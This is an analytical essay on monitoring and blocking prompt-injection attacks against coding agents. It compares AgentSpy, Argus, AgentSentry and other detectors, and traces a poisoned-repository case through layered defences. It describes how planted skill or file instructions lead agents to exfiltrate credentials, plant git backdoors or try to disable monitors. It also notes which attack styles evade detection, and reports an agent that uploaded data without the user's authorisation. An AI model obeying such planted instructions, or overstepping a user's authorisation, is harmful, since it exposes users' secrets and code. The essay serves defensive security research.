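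Detecting a departure from the user's request requires interpreting what the user wanted. Bühler and colleagues cite a case that OpenAI disclosed, in which an agent already had the right data on its own machine but uploaded it to a public website to get a URL it could cite. The user hadn't authorised the upload, though nobody had planted instructions.

The three meanings can conflict. A sensible rule would flag an agent for replacing old login keys, even when the developer asked it to. A steered model that adds a harmful line to a file the user wanted edited may break no rule and use only its usual tools.

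An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of an attack. Brömme (2026), in *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes*, adds that a missing record doesn't prove nothing happened. The proposed monitor would also flag when it didn't observe an expected event, such as an approval before a privileged action, and would report "unknown" if the recording had gaps. The proposal is conceptual and has no measured detection rate.

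### Detecting and blocking

A detector can raise an alarm and let the action continue, or it can stop the action. Argus, the kernel-level defence that Kashyap and colleagues compared with CaMeL, can run in either mode with the same checks.

A detector can block an action only if it decides before the action takes effect, using only what has happened so far. This works better for prohibitions than for obligations. Bühler and colleagues give the example of requiring an agent to follow its developers' guidance. The agent may still do so until the run ends, so a monitor can report the failure only afterwards.

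A false alarm takes up the time of whoever reads it, while a mistaken block interrupts the user's work, so a company might accept a rule that raises alarms but find the same rule too disruptive as a block. However, a block still works overnight, when an alarm may go unread for hours.

### What the agent's own log leaves out

The harness usually keeps a log of the model's stated reasoning, its tool calls and their results. If a tool call starts a script, the log shows the command and whatever the script printed, but not which files the script opened or which servers it contacted.

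Bühler and colleagues illustrate this with a skill, a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent can use for a particular kind of task. An attacker adds an instruction to a citation-checking skill, telling the agent to refresh a cache with one of the included scripts. The script uploads the user's private keys and then performs the citation check the user expected. The agent's log shows one command that finished successfully, but the system-call records show a program opening a private key and then connecting to an unfamiliar server.

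A recorder in the kernel can follow every process that descends from the agent. It also doesn't rely on the agent's account of itself, which may be misleading, or missing if the model provider encrypts the reasoning.

System calls have gaps of their own, so the best place to watch depends on what the observer needs to know.

| Where the monitor watches | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
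| The agent's own log | The user's request, tool calls and results | What programs do after a tool call starts them |
| System calls | Programs started, files opened and connections made | The user's purpose, and what remote services do |
| A network proxy | Destinations, and message contents if it decrypts them | Actions that stay on the machine |
| A remote service's log | Requests that the service received | Whether the user or planted text led to a request |

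### AgentSpy's fixed rules

AgentSpy, which Bühler and colleagues published in October 2026, runs an agent in a Firecracker microVM and records its activity from outside the agent. For security, it applies fixed rules to individual system calls. The rules flag four kinds of activity:

- reading credentials and other secrets;
- changing or deleting files outside the workspace;
- running programs from untrusted locations or gaining extra privileges;
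- connecting to servers that aren't on a list for the task.

Bühler and colleagues tested the rules on one case from each of five attack categories: data theft, data destruction, denial of service (making a machine or service unusable), malware, and backdoors. In each case, an instruction in a skill led the agent to a harmful script. They ran Codex on each case five times with the instruction and five times without it, for 50 runs in all. They used GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because earlier research had found it easy to attack this way.

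The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs that contained the instruction. AgentSpy flagged 14 of these, including every case of theft, destruction, denial of service and malware. The four it missed were all backdoors, in which the script added an attacker's repository to the places where the project's git software could send code. This changed a file inside the workspace and required no network connection, so none of the rules applied. If the agent later sent code to that repository, AgentSpy would raise an alarm only once the transfer had begun.

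A rule against adding repositories would catch the backdoor, but developers sometimes add them for good reasons. Bühler and colleagues suggest applying the rule only to tasks that shouldn't require adding a repository.

The overall detection rate of 78% (14 of 18) is less informative than it looks because fixed rules tend to give the same result each time an attack is repeated. The experiment therefore provides closer to five independent results than 18. A different mix of attacks could give a much higher or lower rate.

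AgentSpy's rules also largely overlap with the restrictions in a coding agent's sandbox. A strict sandbox would have blocked several of these attacks at an early step, so adding the same rules as alarms would mainly provide a record, with little extra protection. But Bühler and colleagues designed AgentSpy to test a skill before anyone relies on it. The attack runs to completion in a disposable machine, where an investigator can observe all of it.

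One trial without an alarm is weak evidence that a skill is safe. AgentSpy raised an alarm in only 14 of the 25 runs with a malicious instruction, because the agent didn't carry out the attack in seven runs and the rules didn't detect it in the other four. Repeating the trial would help when the agent carries out an attack only some of the time, but not when the rules don't cover the attack.

The monitoring caused no statistically significant slowdown. However, with only ten runs per condition, the timing test could detect only a large one.

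### What zero false alarms can show

Bühler and colleagues report no false positives across the 50 runs. But the agent carried out an attack in 18 of them, so only the other 32 could test whether AgentSpy raises false alarms when nothing harmful happens. These were the 25 runs without the instruction and the seven with it in which the agent didn't carry out the attack.

Zero alarms in a small sample is compatible with a fairly high false positive rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no alarms in *n* independent harmless runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a conventional upper limit for the rate:

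*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 50 runs the limit is about 5.8%, and for 32 it is about 8.9%.

Suppose a company has 1,000 agent runs a day and one of them contains an attack. If AgentSpy detects 78% of attacks, the usefulness of its alarms depends heavily on its false positive rate.

| False positive rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 8.9% | 89 | About 1 in 115 |
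| 5.8% | 58 | About 1 in 76 |
| 1% | 10 | About 1 in 14 |
| 0.1% | 1 | Slightly less than half |

At five minutes per alarm, the highest rate would keep one person busy for almost seven and a half hours a day. That person would usually find nothing, and would have the same reason to become careless as a user who approves hundreds of harmless commands.

The true rate could be much lower than 8.9%, or even zero. But to show that it was below 0.1%, the researchers would need about 3,000 independent harmless runs without an alarm. They had 32 runs, which weren't fully independent because they came from only five tasks.

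The choice of tasks may matter more than the sample size. In the security test, the list of permitted servers had to include little more than the model provider. In Bühler and colleagues' other experiment, there were 77 ordinary tasks, and on 31 of them GPT-5.6 Terra contacted a server other than the model provider's in at least one run. If the list had contained only the model provider, AgentSpy would have raised alarms on those 31 tasks, or two-fifths of the total.

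Users can add servers to the list for each task. Fixed rules flag the same harmless action every time, so one addition can prevent many false alarms. But an attacker can also contact any added server without raising an alarm.

### How Argus compares system calls with the request

Argus, published in November 2026, tries to judge whether an action fits the user's task. It runs on Linux and attaches to an existing agent without any change to the agent's code. Kashyap and colleagues describe a process that works roughly as follows:

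1. **Capturing the request.** Argus copies the text that the agent sends to its model, before encryption. It accepts a passage as the user's only if the same text came through a channel reserved for the user, such as the keyboard or the command that started the agent. Text from a web page or tool result doesn't arrive this way, so it can't become part of the request.
2. **Deriving rights.** A language model reads only the user's text and lists the files and servers it names, along with what the user wants done to each. Ordinary code then discards any target that the user didn't name and any right to change or delete that the user's words don't support. If the user asks for a summary of a report, the agent may read the report but not delete it. The agent also gets general rights to its workspace and to a list of common services, such as a package registry.
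3. **Holding risky operations.** Reading files, starting programs and writing inside the workspace go ahead at once. If a process tries to send data to an unapproved server, change a file outside the permitted folders or delete a file that existed before the session, code in the kernel pauses the process before the operation takes effect.
4. **Tracking sensitive data.** When a process reads a credential, Argus marks it. The mark spreads to files the process writes, to programs it starts and to other processes that receive its output. A marked process can send data freely only to destinations that came from the user's request. Being on the general list of services is no longer enough.
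5. **Consulting a model.** If the user's request and the general rules don't settle a risky operation, Argus asks a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, whether it fits the task. The model receives the request, the operation, the chain of programs behind it and a list of sensitive files they have read. It has to approve with a confidence of at least 0.7.
6. **Stopping the offender.** If the answer is no, or doesn't arrive in time, Argus ends the paused process and any processes it started. The agent continues and can look for another way to do the task. After ten such interventions, Argus ends the whole session.

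An ordinary sandbox might allow one process to read a credential and another to contact a package registry without connecting the two actions. The tracking in step 4 lets Argus connect them. The marks also spread to the agent when it receives output from a marked process, and they last for the session. As a result, after one legitimate use of a credential, even routine connections to the registry may need the second model's approval.

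Argus is partly deterministic and partly probabilistic. An attacker can't add a right to the user's request by rewording planted text. But the second model must judge whether an operation is plausible, and the file names and command arguments it reads may contain an attacker's text. It is instructed to treat any embedded request for approval as a sign of injection, which should help but is not a guarantee.

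### How well Argus worked

Kashyap and colleagues built ORBIT, a benchmark of 126 attack scenarios and 43 harmless ones. The agent runs real shell commands, unlike in benchmarks that simulate tools. Each successful attack leaves evidence, such as a particular file or network event, and the researchers checked for this evidence instead of relying on Argus's alarms. As in the CaMeL comparison, an attack counted as successful if it worked in any of five runs.

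| Model | Attack success without Argus | With Argus | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

The improvement for GPT-5.1 is a little smaller than it appears in the table. The results by attack type show that the totals leave out 15 scenarios in which planted text tells the agent to switch off the monitor, except for GPT-5.1's total with Argus, which includes them. Without those scenarios, GPT-5.1's attack success rate with Argus is 44.1%, still less than half the rate without Argus. On all 126 scenarios, Argus defended GPT-5.1 in eight more than CaMeL did.

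Warnings in the prompt greatly reduced attack success in the INFUSE tests but barely helped here. When told to ignore commands in tool output, GPT-5.1 resisted the attack in only 3.6% of scenarios. The stricter scoring may explain part of the difference, since a warning had to work in all five runs to count.

The false positive rates come from small samples. GLM-5.2 wrongly flagged 12 of 43 harmless scenarios (27.9%), including all five that involved web pages. In the example of 1,000 daily runs, that rate would produce about 279 false alarms a day. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged none, which is compatible with true rates of up to about 6.7%.

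Because Argus stops only one process, a false alarm doesn't necessarily ruin the task. The share of user tasks completed fell by at most 1.6 percentage points for any model. But Kashyap and colleagues say in one place that these figures come from attacked runs and in another that they come from harmless runs, so it isn't clear how often false alarms prevented an agent from finishing.

Argus's results also depended strongly on the type of attack. The next table gives attack success without and with Argus for six types, each with 15 scenarios per model. It omits Opus 4.7, which resisted at least 86% of these attacks on its own and all of them with Argus.

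| Attack | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running an attacker's commands | 100% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 7% → 7% |
| Leaking details from build logs | 100% → 0% | 100% → 7% | 80% → 20% |
| Stealing credentials | 100% → 27% | 0% → 0% | 7% → 7% |
| Instructions in a local file | 100% → 53% | 100% → 53% | 100% → 80% |
| Instructions in a web page | 100% → 53% | 100% → 60% | 87% → 80% |
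| Instructions in search results | 100% → 80% | 100% → 67% | 100% → 60% |

The perfect result on command execution comes from GPT-5.1 alone. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 already refused all these attacks, and Argus made no difference to GLM-5.2's single failure. The build-log result is stronger evidence because attack success fell sharply for three models.

Argus did much worse when the attack resembled ordinary reading and browsing. Starting an unexpected program or contacting an unfamiliar server leaves a distinctive trace, but a web request that leaks private data may use the same program and system calls as one that fetches documentation. The decision then depends on how the second model interprets the task.

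Other parts of the benchmark tested attacks on Argus itself. No planted instruction switched it off, though Argus failed to detect some of the attempts. The monitor runs under a separate user account, outside the agent's processes, and the agent has no permission to stop it. Six further scenarios probed the rules for network connections. With Argus, the number of scenarios in which attacks succeeded fell from three to none for Opus 4.7, but didn't fall for the other three models. Six scenarios are too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that attackers who know the rules can find actions that pass.

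Argus also can't protect against instructions the user supplies. When the benchmark put the hostile instruction in the user's task, attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded in 14 of 15 scenarios. Argus doesn't claim to catch harm done entirely through permitted actions, such as writing incorrect content to a file the user asked the agent to edit.

Kashyap and colleagues consider the added delay negligible, but the 21 milliseconds they report covers only attaching Argus to an agent, not waiting for the second model's verdict on a held operation. Argus also follows only one process tree, so it can't connect the actions of several agents that run separately and pass data to one another.

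### The same limit in records of tool calls

Other detectors look for attacks in the sequence of tool calls rather than in system calls. In *AgentSentry*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared three of these detectors on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen3-Max. AgentArmor analyses the sequence as if it were code, looking for steps that break its constraints. TraceAegis looks for departures from normal behaviour. ProvSEEK uses a language model to trace where information came from.

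One set of attacks used conspicuous instructions presented as urgent. Another imitated technical documentation, including tool names and the values to pass to them. The table shows the range of results across the three models.

| Detector | Success of conspicuous attacks | Success of documentation-style attacks | Harmless tasks interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29–33% | 30–74% | 0% |
| AgentArmor | 0% | 1–9% | 9–11% |
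| TraceAegis | 2–3% | 4–6% | 34–36% |
| ProvSEEK | 3–6% | 31–48% | 51–56% |

All three detectors did worse when the planted text resembled documentation. With GPT-4o, ProvSEEK was no better than having no detector. Zhang and colleagues explain that a sequence of tool calls can look valid even if an attacker caused the agent to choose it. Tracing the information to its source isn't enough to detect the attack, because the same tool can return both useful and hostile text.

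TraceAegis kept attack success low but interrupted about a third of harmless tasks. Zhang and colleagues attribute these interruptions to the variety of legitimate work, which includes optional steps and unusual ways of reaching the same result. Bühler and colleagues' similarity scores suggest the same problem.

These results come from researchers who were promoting a rival defence. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found that AgentDojo's attacks are relatively weak, so all three detectors might perform worse against stronger ones.

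To test whether the agent's next action depends on suspicious text, AgentSentry removes the text and reruns the model without executing any actions. If the model no longer proposes the same action, AgentSentry continues the task from the cleaned context. None of the 949 attacks on each model succeeded, and AgentSentry interrupted only 2–5% of harmless tasks. The reruns increased the average time for a harmless task with Qwen3-Max from 17 to 38 seconds.

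AgentSentry was less successful when the planted text took effect many steps later, and 11 of 96 such attacks succeeded. In another test, two of 19 attacks adapted to AgentSentry's design succeeded. Both gave the agent a false recipient for a message as though it were an ordinary fact, so they contained no instructions for AgentSentry to find and remove.

### What an alarm is worth afterwards

An alarm is most useful before the harm is complete. In the citation-checking example, one program opened the private key and then sent it out, probably within a second. A person could not have read an alarm about the key being opened in time to stop it from being sent. Argus deals with this by allowing the read, marking the process and holding its attempt to send data.

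Even after an attacker has stolen data, the company can use an alarm to identify which password or key to replace, which may prevent further theft. An alarm helps less with a stolen document, because the company can't change the attacker's copy.

If a harmful program has already run, stopping it may not be enough. It could have changed the project's code, added a start-up file or created another way into the system. System-call records help the company find out what else the program did, even if the alarm came too late to block anything. Rebuilding the agent's environment is safer than trying to undo each change, but somebody still has to check the project files.

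An alarm can also help investigators find the text that caused the attack. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that downloads a software release and uploads it to a repository. Instructions on the release page lead the agent to register the attacker's login key and later clear its working memory. Clearing the memory triggers an investigation. Investigators work backwards from there to find the login key, which they can revoke, and the release page.

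AgentTracer automates this search. It finds the user's request that preceded the alarm, links tool calls whose results influenced later decisions, and compares each call with the request. It then traces the unauthorised calls back to where the planted text entered. Yao and colleagues tested it on logs of successful attacks, mixed with 9,000 unrelated tool calls from harmless work. AgentTracer correctly identified the entry point in 94.17% of cases.

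This method needs an alarm to start from and a log that the attacker hasn't altered. Because it uses the agent's own log, it can identify the tool call that started a script but not necessarily what the script did.

Some attacks, such as a leak through an authorised service, may never raise an alarm. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool results before they reach the model, even though this adds delay and may miss some attacks.

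### When a virtual machine hides the agent

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers to watch for suspicious programs. When security teams evaluated Claude Cowork, they asked Anthropic why their EDR software couldn't monitor activity inside it. Cowork runs in a virtual machine, which looks like a single program from the host computer, so the isolation that confines an agent steered by injected instructions also hides what the agent's code is doing.

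Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* confirms that EDR tools can't inspect activity in the virtual machine and describes this as intentional. The agent's loop and local tool servers now run outside the virtual machine, and Anthropic says the file tools do too, so host security software should be able to watch these parts as it would any other application. But shell commands and new code still run inside, and these are what a company would most want to watch after an injection.

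Claude Code's sandbox avoids this particular problem because its commands run as ordinary processes on the host's kernel, where security software can observe them, although it may not show which request led to them. In *SentinelOne’s Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is ‘Flying Blind’*, Alspach (2026) reports a broader complaint from the company's product chief, who argues that conventional EDR often can't see what happens inside agent platforms. SentinelOne sells security software, so it has an interest in describing the gap as large.

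Anthropic's partial remedy is to let administrators export records of Cowork's activity, including user prompts, model responses, tool use and errors. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, the records also show whether the user approved each tool action or existing permissions allowed it automatically. A shared identifier links all the events that follow from one prompt.

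In May, Anthropic described these exports as logs that administrators retrieve afterwards and acknowledged that this wasn't live monitoring. Its monitoring guide now describes a real-time stream, which should shorten the delay. Other companies are also making the records easier to use. *TrendAI adds Claude session visibility for security teams* (Veloso, 2026) reports that TrendAI's security platform can show prompts, responses and tool calls from Claude Code and Cowork next to data from a customer's computers and network.

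A record of tool calls shows that the agent ran a script in the virtual machine, but it still doesn't show which files the script opened. AgentSpy was built to fill this gap, and filling it requires a monitor inside the virtual machine. Frontier's *CrowdStrike Moves Security Inside Anthropic Claude Cowork* (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike has integrated its Falcon Guardian software with Cowork's virtual machine.

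A monitor inside the virtual machine can observe more but is less protected, because it shares a kernel with the code it is watching. An attacker who took control of that kernel might be able to switch the monitor off or falsify its records. A company can reduce this risk by sending the records out of the virtual machine as they are made, and by investigating if they suddenly stop.

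## One poisoned repository followed through the four layers

Kashyap and colleagues illustrate Argus with a case that can also be followed through the other three layers. A user asks a coding agent to fix a failing test in a project folder. One file the agent reads contains an instruction to send the user's AWS credential, which is stored outside the project folder, to an unfamiliar server. The case is not one of the attacks in their benchmark.

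Assume that the model obeys. Assume also that the instruction tells the agent to run a program that the attacker has put in the repository. The agent works on a developer's Linux computer, with all four layers in place:

- **Sandbox.** The developer has turned on Claude Code's sandbox. Commands can write to the project and reach one public package registry. Strict settings refuse every other server and stop Claude from retrying a blocked command outside the sandbox.
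- **Constrained interface.** The agent has file tools that work only in the project, a shell inside the sandbox, and a tool that pushes changes to one branch. GitHub limits Copilot's cloud agent in a similar way: it can push to a single branch and can't run git commands directly.
- **Approval.** A person approves shell commands and file edits.
- **Anomaly detection.** Argus runs in blocking mode.

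This account is based on published designs and has not been tested on a working system. Building one would take some engineering. For example, Claude Code's sandbox sends connections through a proxy outside the sandbox, but Argus assesses a connection by the process that opens it. Argus would therefore need a way to trace each of the proxy's connections to the command that requested it.

| Stage | Sandbox | Interface | Approval | Anomaly detection |
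|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the file | Allows it | Allows it | No prompt | Records it |
| The model requests an action | No process to limit yet | Checks the request | Not yet involved | No process to watch yet |
| A preview appears | Not involved | Not involved | A person can refuse | Not involved |
| The program starts | Confines it | Can't control it | Already given | Records it |
| The program looks for the credential | Allows it by default | Can't control it | No prompt | Marks the process |
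| The program tries to connect | Refuses | Can't control it | No prompt under strict settings | Holds the connection |
| The program writes something to run later | Blocks it outside the project and in protected files | Can't control it | No prompt | Holds it outside the project only |
| The session ends | Stops applying | Stops applying | A person can review the changes | Leaves a record |

### From the planted text to the preview

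No layer stops the agent from reading the file, and none should, because the agent can't fix the test without reading the project. Argus records the read and allows it.

In Argus, reading the planted text doesn't give the agent any new permissions. Kashyap and colleagues refuse to derive permissions even from the model's own messages, because a model steered by an injection tends to repeat the targets the attacker named and could otherwise approve its own action.

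When the model requests an action, only the interface layer has anything to check. If the model calls a file tool to read the credential, the tool rejects the call because the file is outside the project. If the model puts the same request in a shell command, the interface passes it on because the shell accepts any text.

The person then sees the command. If it names a credential file and an unfamiliar server, a careful developer has good reason to refuse. If it only starts a program from the repository, the preview may show little more than the program's name. Bühler and colleagues point out that putting the harmful commands in a script also hides them from anyone who reviews only the instructions telling the agent to run it.

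An approval classifier has the same problem. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code's auto mode didn't detect attacks hidden inside scripts, because the command line didn't show what the scripts would do.

Their own system, Tether, runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system and records its system calls, while a proxy holds back any network requests. Tether keeps the file changes and forwards the requests only if a written policy allows everything the command did. In this case, the record would show a program opening a credential file, whatever the program was called. Tether uses the record to decide automatically, but a harness could also show it to a person as a much better preview than the command's text.

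In many set-ups, no preview would appear. Claude Code's sandbox has an auto-allow mode that runs most sandboxed commands without asking, and Codex's usual preset does the same for commands in the workspace. This is a reasonable way to reduce approval prompts, but the attacker's program could start without anyone approving it.

### The program runs

Suppose the person approves the program because its name looks harmless. The attacker's code is now running on the developer's computer, so the attacker has achieved remote code execution. The sandbox limits what the program can reach but doesn't check where it came from. Argus records new processes without holding them, so it is likely to stop the program only when the program tries an action that Argus does hold.

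The program next looks for the credential, which sandboxed commands in Claude Code can read by default. The developer can block the file with a sandbox rule, but Anthropic notes that such a rule doesn't stop Claude's built-in reading tool, which follows permission rules instead. A developer who sets only the sandbox rule may wrongly believe that the agent can't read the credential. A permission rule that denies reading the file blocks both the tool and sandboxed commands, because Claude Code also applies such rules to the sandbox.

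Argus doesn't block the read either. It marks the process, and the mark follows the data to any program that receives it.

It is safer if the credential isn't there to read. In Codex's cloud version, secrets are available during setup, and OpenAI removes them before the agent starts work. Anthropic notes that a credential can't leak from a sandbox it never entered, whether the cause is an attacker, a careless user or the model's own mistake.

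### The connection

The program has no direct route to the network, and the proxy blocks its connection to the attacker's server because the server isn't on the allowlist. This control is deterministic and doesn't depend on anyone recognising the attack.

With Claude Code's default settings, the command would instead wait for the user to decide whether to allow the new server. This second prompt could be more useful than the first, because a developer fixing a test may not question a script from the project but may well wonder why it needs to contact an unknown server.

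Codex's network access is off by default. If it is turned on and neither the user nor an administrator has also turned on a network policy, commands can connect anywhere and could send out the credential.

If the sandbox had let the connection through, Argus would have paused it. The user's request doesn't name the server, and the process trying to connect carries the mark from the credential, so Argus would have referred the upload to its second model. In Kashyap and colleagues' illustration, that model classifies uploading a credential as unrelated to fixing a test. Argus would then have ended the program making the upload, and the agent would have carried on.

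Letting the agent continue preserves the user's work, but the planted text stays in the model's context. The model may try another way of carrying out the attacker's instructions, and Argus ends the session only after ten interventions. Claude Code's sandbox likewise reports to the model which server was refused. When the agent tries to upload a credential, pausing and telling the user after the first refusal would be safer.

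### What the attacker can leave behind

The program may also try to plant code that will run later. If it tries to change a shell start-up file in the user's home folder, the sandbox blocks the write and Argus would hold it.

Argus lets the agent's processes change any file inside the project. The sandbox does too, except for files that could cause code to run, such as hooks and the settings for local tool servers. The sandbox would also have blocked the backdoor that AgentSpy missed, because Claude Code and Codex both stop sandboxed commands from changing a project's git settings.

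Neither layer protects CLAUDE.md or ordinary source code. The program could therefore leave an instruction for the next session or alter the project itself.

Argus's marks last only for the session, but the project folder remains afterwards, so any copy of the credential that the program saved there would probably be unmarked the next time the agent ran. Anyone cleaning up should search the project for copies and replace the credential even if the upload seems to have failed.

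Activity records can help the developer work out what happened after an attack, though they don't prevent one. Codex exports these records only if somebody turned this on beforehand, and by default they leave out the text of the user's prompts. OpenAI keeps such records in its own deployment to audit what the agent did.

### Removing one layer at a time

The table repeats the case with one layer missing. The person still approves the attacker's program whenever there is a prompt.

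| Layer removed | Result | What the layer contributes |
|---|---|---|
| None | The program runs and reads the credential but can't send it to the attacker's server. It can change ordinary project files. | |
| Sandbox | The program has the user's full access. Argus holds the upload and any changes outside the project, but not changes to hooks or settings inside it. | Prevents the upload and limits other damage |
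| Interface | The result is the same. If the agent could also reach a code host with the user's login, it could push to other branches. | Limits actions on outside services |
| Approval | The result is the same. A command that was openly harmful would now run too. | Prevents only what a person recognises as harmful |
| Anomaly detection | The sandbox still refuses the upload, but nothing would hold an upload to a permitted server. Nobody outside the session may learn of the attempt. | Prevents what it holds and reports the rest |

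Removing the sandbox makes the most difference in this case, and Claude Code leaves it off until the user enables it. Without the sandbox, the credential's safety depends on Argus and its second model, which didn't stop every theft in Kashyap and colleagues' benchmark. If Argus were only reporting, the credential would be stolen, and the alarm would mainly help the developer identify which one to replace.

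The interface does little to stop this attack, because the attack needs only a shell and the interface includes one. It would matter more if the attacker wanted to change the project's main branch or post a message in the user's name.

The effect of removing approval depends on how the developer removes it. In Claude Code's mode that bypasses permission prompts, commands can by default connect to unlisted servers, and Claude can retry a blocked command outside the sandbox without asking. The strict settings in this case prevent both. Without them, turning off the prompts would also remove much of the sandbox's protection.

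Saved permissions can weaken the sandbox in a similar way. Anthropic warns that a rule allowing a command also approves a retry of that command outside the sandbox. Before reducing the number of permission prompts, developers should therefore turn off these retries and set a strict list of allowed servers.

### Harmful code in the file the user asked to change

All four layers may fail to stop a different version of the attack. Suppose the planted instruction tells the agent to fix the test and, in the same source file, add code that does harm when somebody else runs the program. The instruction doesn't mention a credential or a server.

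The sandbox allows the edit because the file is in the project. The interface allows it because editing that file is the agent's job. If the harmful code does nothing while the agent runs the tests, there is no unusual connection or file access to detect. The harmful lines are in the preview, so the person approving the edit can stop it, but only if they understand what the lines do.

The makers of these controls acknowledge this limit. Kashyap and colleagues exclude such attacks from Argus's guarantees. Sistla and colleagues conclude that no formal monitor can prevent harm that lies purely in the meaning of the content without making the agent much less useful. NVIDIA leaves the risk of manipulated output to users.

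The closest published experiment found little effect from planted instructions, though it tested a milder attack. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) planted hostile versions of the instruction files that agents load at the start of a session. The files presented removing defensive checks, such as array bounds checks, as good engineering practice. Claude Code and two configurations of another agent, OpenCode, each worked on up to 36 programming tasks with and without the files.

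The share of secure solutions changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern. In 30 of the 204 comparisons, only one of the two solutions was secure. It was the one written without the hostile file in 15 cases and the one written with it in the other 15, which is what chance variation would produce.

However, each agent attempted each task only once per condition, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The files also encouraged careless code rather than asking for a deliberate backdoor. The results therefore don't show how often a model would obey the instruction in this case, where the model is assumed to obey.

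The study is more informative about how to check an agent's work, because it shows that passing functional tests is weak evidence that code is secure. Between 80% and 92% of solutions passed the tests in every condition, yet security differed in about one comparison in seven.

The agent's closing message is no more dependable. Claude Code mentioned the instruction file in about two-thirds of its closing messages, while OpenCode almost never did. In 18 sessions, the agent's reasoning described the file as an attack, but only four of those 18 closing messages mentioned the file. Recognising the attack didn't reliably protect the code either. In one session, the agent decided to ignore the file but still produced an insecure solution, although it had produced a secure one without the file.

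### Review and tests before the code is merged

The harmful code does no damage until somebody runs it, so the developer's team still has time to find it. A second reviewer helps because the person who requested the fix may be satisfied once the test passes. GitHub doesn't let Copilot's cloud agent approve or merge its own pull requests. According to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, the person who requested the pull request can't approve it either.

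Reviewers can still miss things, especially after approving many harmless changes. They are more likely to spot a problem if changes are kept small and limited to what the user asked for. A reviewer should question a test fix that also adds a network request, even if the request looks ordinary. Santos de Moura and colleagues recommend reviewing changes to agents' instruction files as carefully as code, which could catch a planted instruction before an agent reads it.

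Automatic checks can find some problems that people overlook. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025) describes four such checks: a scan for vulnerable code, a comparison of new dependencies against a database of known problems, a search for exposed secrets, and a review by a model. Copilot tries to fix any problems they find before it finishes the pull request.

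These checks should work best on recognisable mistakes and known bad packages. Code that sends a file to a server may be backing it up or stealing it, and a scanner can't distinguish the two without information about the program's purpose. The model reviewer might detect the difference, but its judgement is probabilistic.

The agent may also be able to edit ordinary tests. A team can reduce this problem by keeping some security tests where the agent can't change them and requiring those tests to pass before a merge. They would still find only the kinds of harm that somebody had thought to test for.

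### Separate machines for building and testing

Just running the tests can set off the harmful code. A build server, which automatically compiles and tests proposed changes, may hold credentials that the agent never had. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that automated workflows may have access to tokens, secrets or repository permissions. By default, GitHub therefore treats Copilot like an outside contributor and waits for a person to approve the run.

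That approval is useful only if the person reads the change first. GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot* advises checking changes to the workflow files especially closely, since these files control what the build server does. GitHub now lets administrators turn off the approval requirement to get test results sooner. If they do, harmful code could run with the build server's access before anyone has read it.

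A separate environment for early tests would reduce this risk without making people wait for a review. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends running agent-generated code on isolated machines, such as virtual machines, and allowing outgoing connections only to approved servers. A team could test new code on a machine like this that holds no valuable credentials, then release it from a different machine once a person has reviewed it. Colleagues who want to try the change before the review should use a similar environment, not an ordinary terminal.

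Isolation protects the build server and the colleague's computer but doesn't make the code safe. If the harmful part does nothing during testing and the reviewer misses it, the team will release it as part of the program. It will then run with whatever access the program has on its users' machines or the company's servers.

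## Whether the layers fail independently

The usual argument for several layers is that an attack that gets past one will meet another. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes defence in depth for agents as "multiple independent controls at different layers", each covering the others' failures.

The claim that layering defences helps has a modest version and a stronger one. In the modest version, each layer stops some attacks that the others would let through, which is enough to make it worth having. In the stronger version, the layers fail independently, so a few mediocre ones add up to a very good defence. Three independent layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss one in a thousand. Christodorescu and colleagues say that layered controls increase the attacker's burden, which requires only the modest version.

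### Lowering the chance of success and capping the damage

A layer can make an attack less likely to steer the model, as the hardened system prompt did in the *Silent Egress* tests, or it can limit what a steered model can do, as the list of permitted domains did in the same tests. *Caging the Agents* treats its prompt-level defence as the most brittle of its four layers and relies on the credential proxy, network policy and gVisor sandbox to limit the damage when the agent obeys an injected instruction.

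Miss rates measure only the chance of success, so they don't capture the benefit of keeping a credential out of the sandbox. Expected loss does, because it multiplies the chance of success by the damage. Suppose a classifier cuts successful attacks from 10% to 1%, and a sandbox cuts the loss from each success from $100,000 to $1,000. The expected loss per attempted attack falls from $10,000 to $10. But this calculation also assumes independence, because it treats the attacks that get past the classifier as no more harmful inside the sandbox than the others.

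### When miss rates can be multiplied

The chance that two layers examining the same attack both miss it is the chance that the first misses it multiplied by the chance that the second misses it *given that the first did*. Using the second layer's overall miss rate instead is correct only if that layer is equally likely to miss an attack whether or not the first layer missed it.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two layers with miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂:

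P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. If ρ is zero, multiplying the layers' miss rates gives the share of attacks that both miss. If ρ is positive, they miss more attacks together than the product predicts, but the second layer still helps whenever it stops an attack that the first let through.

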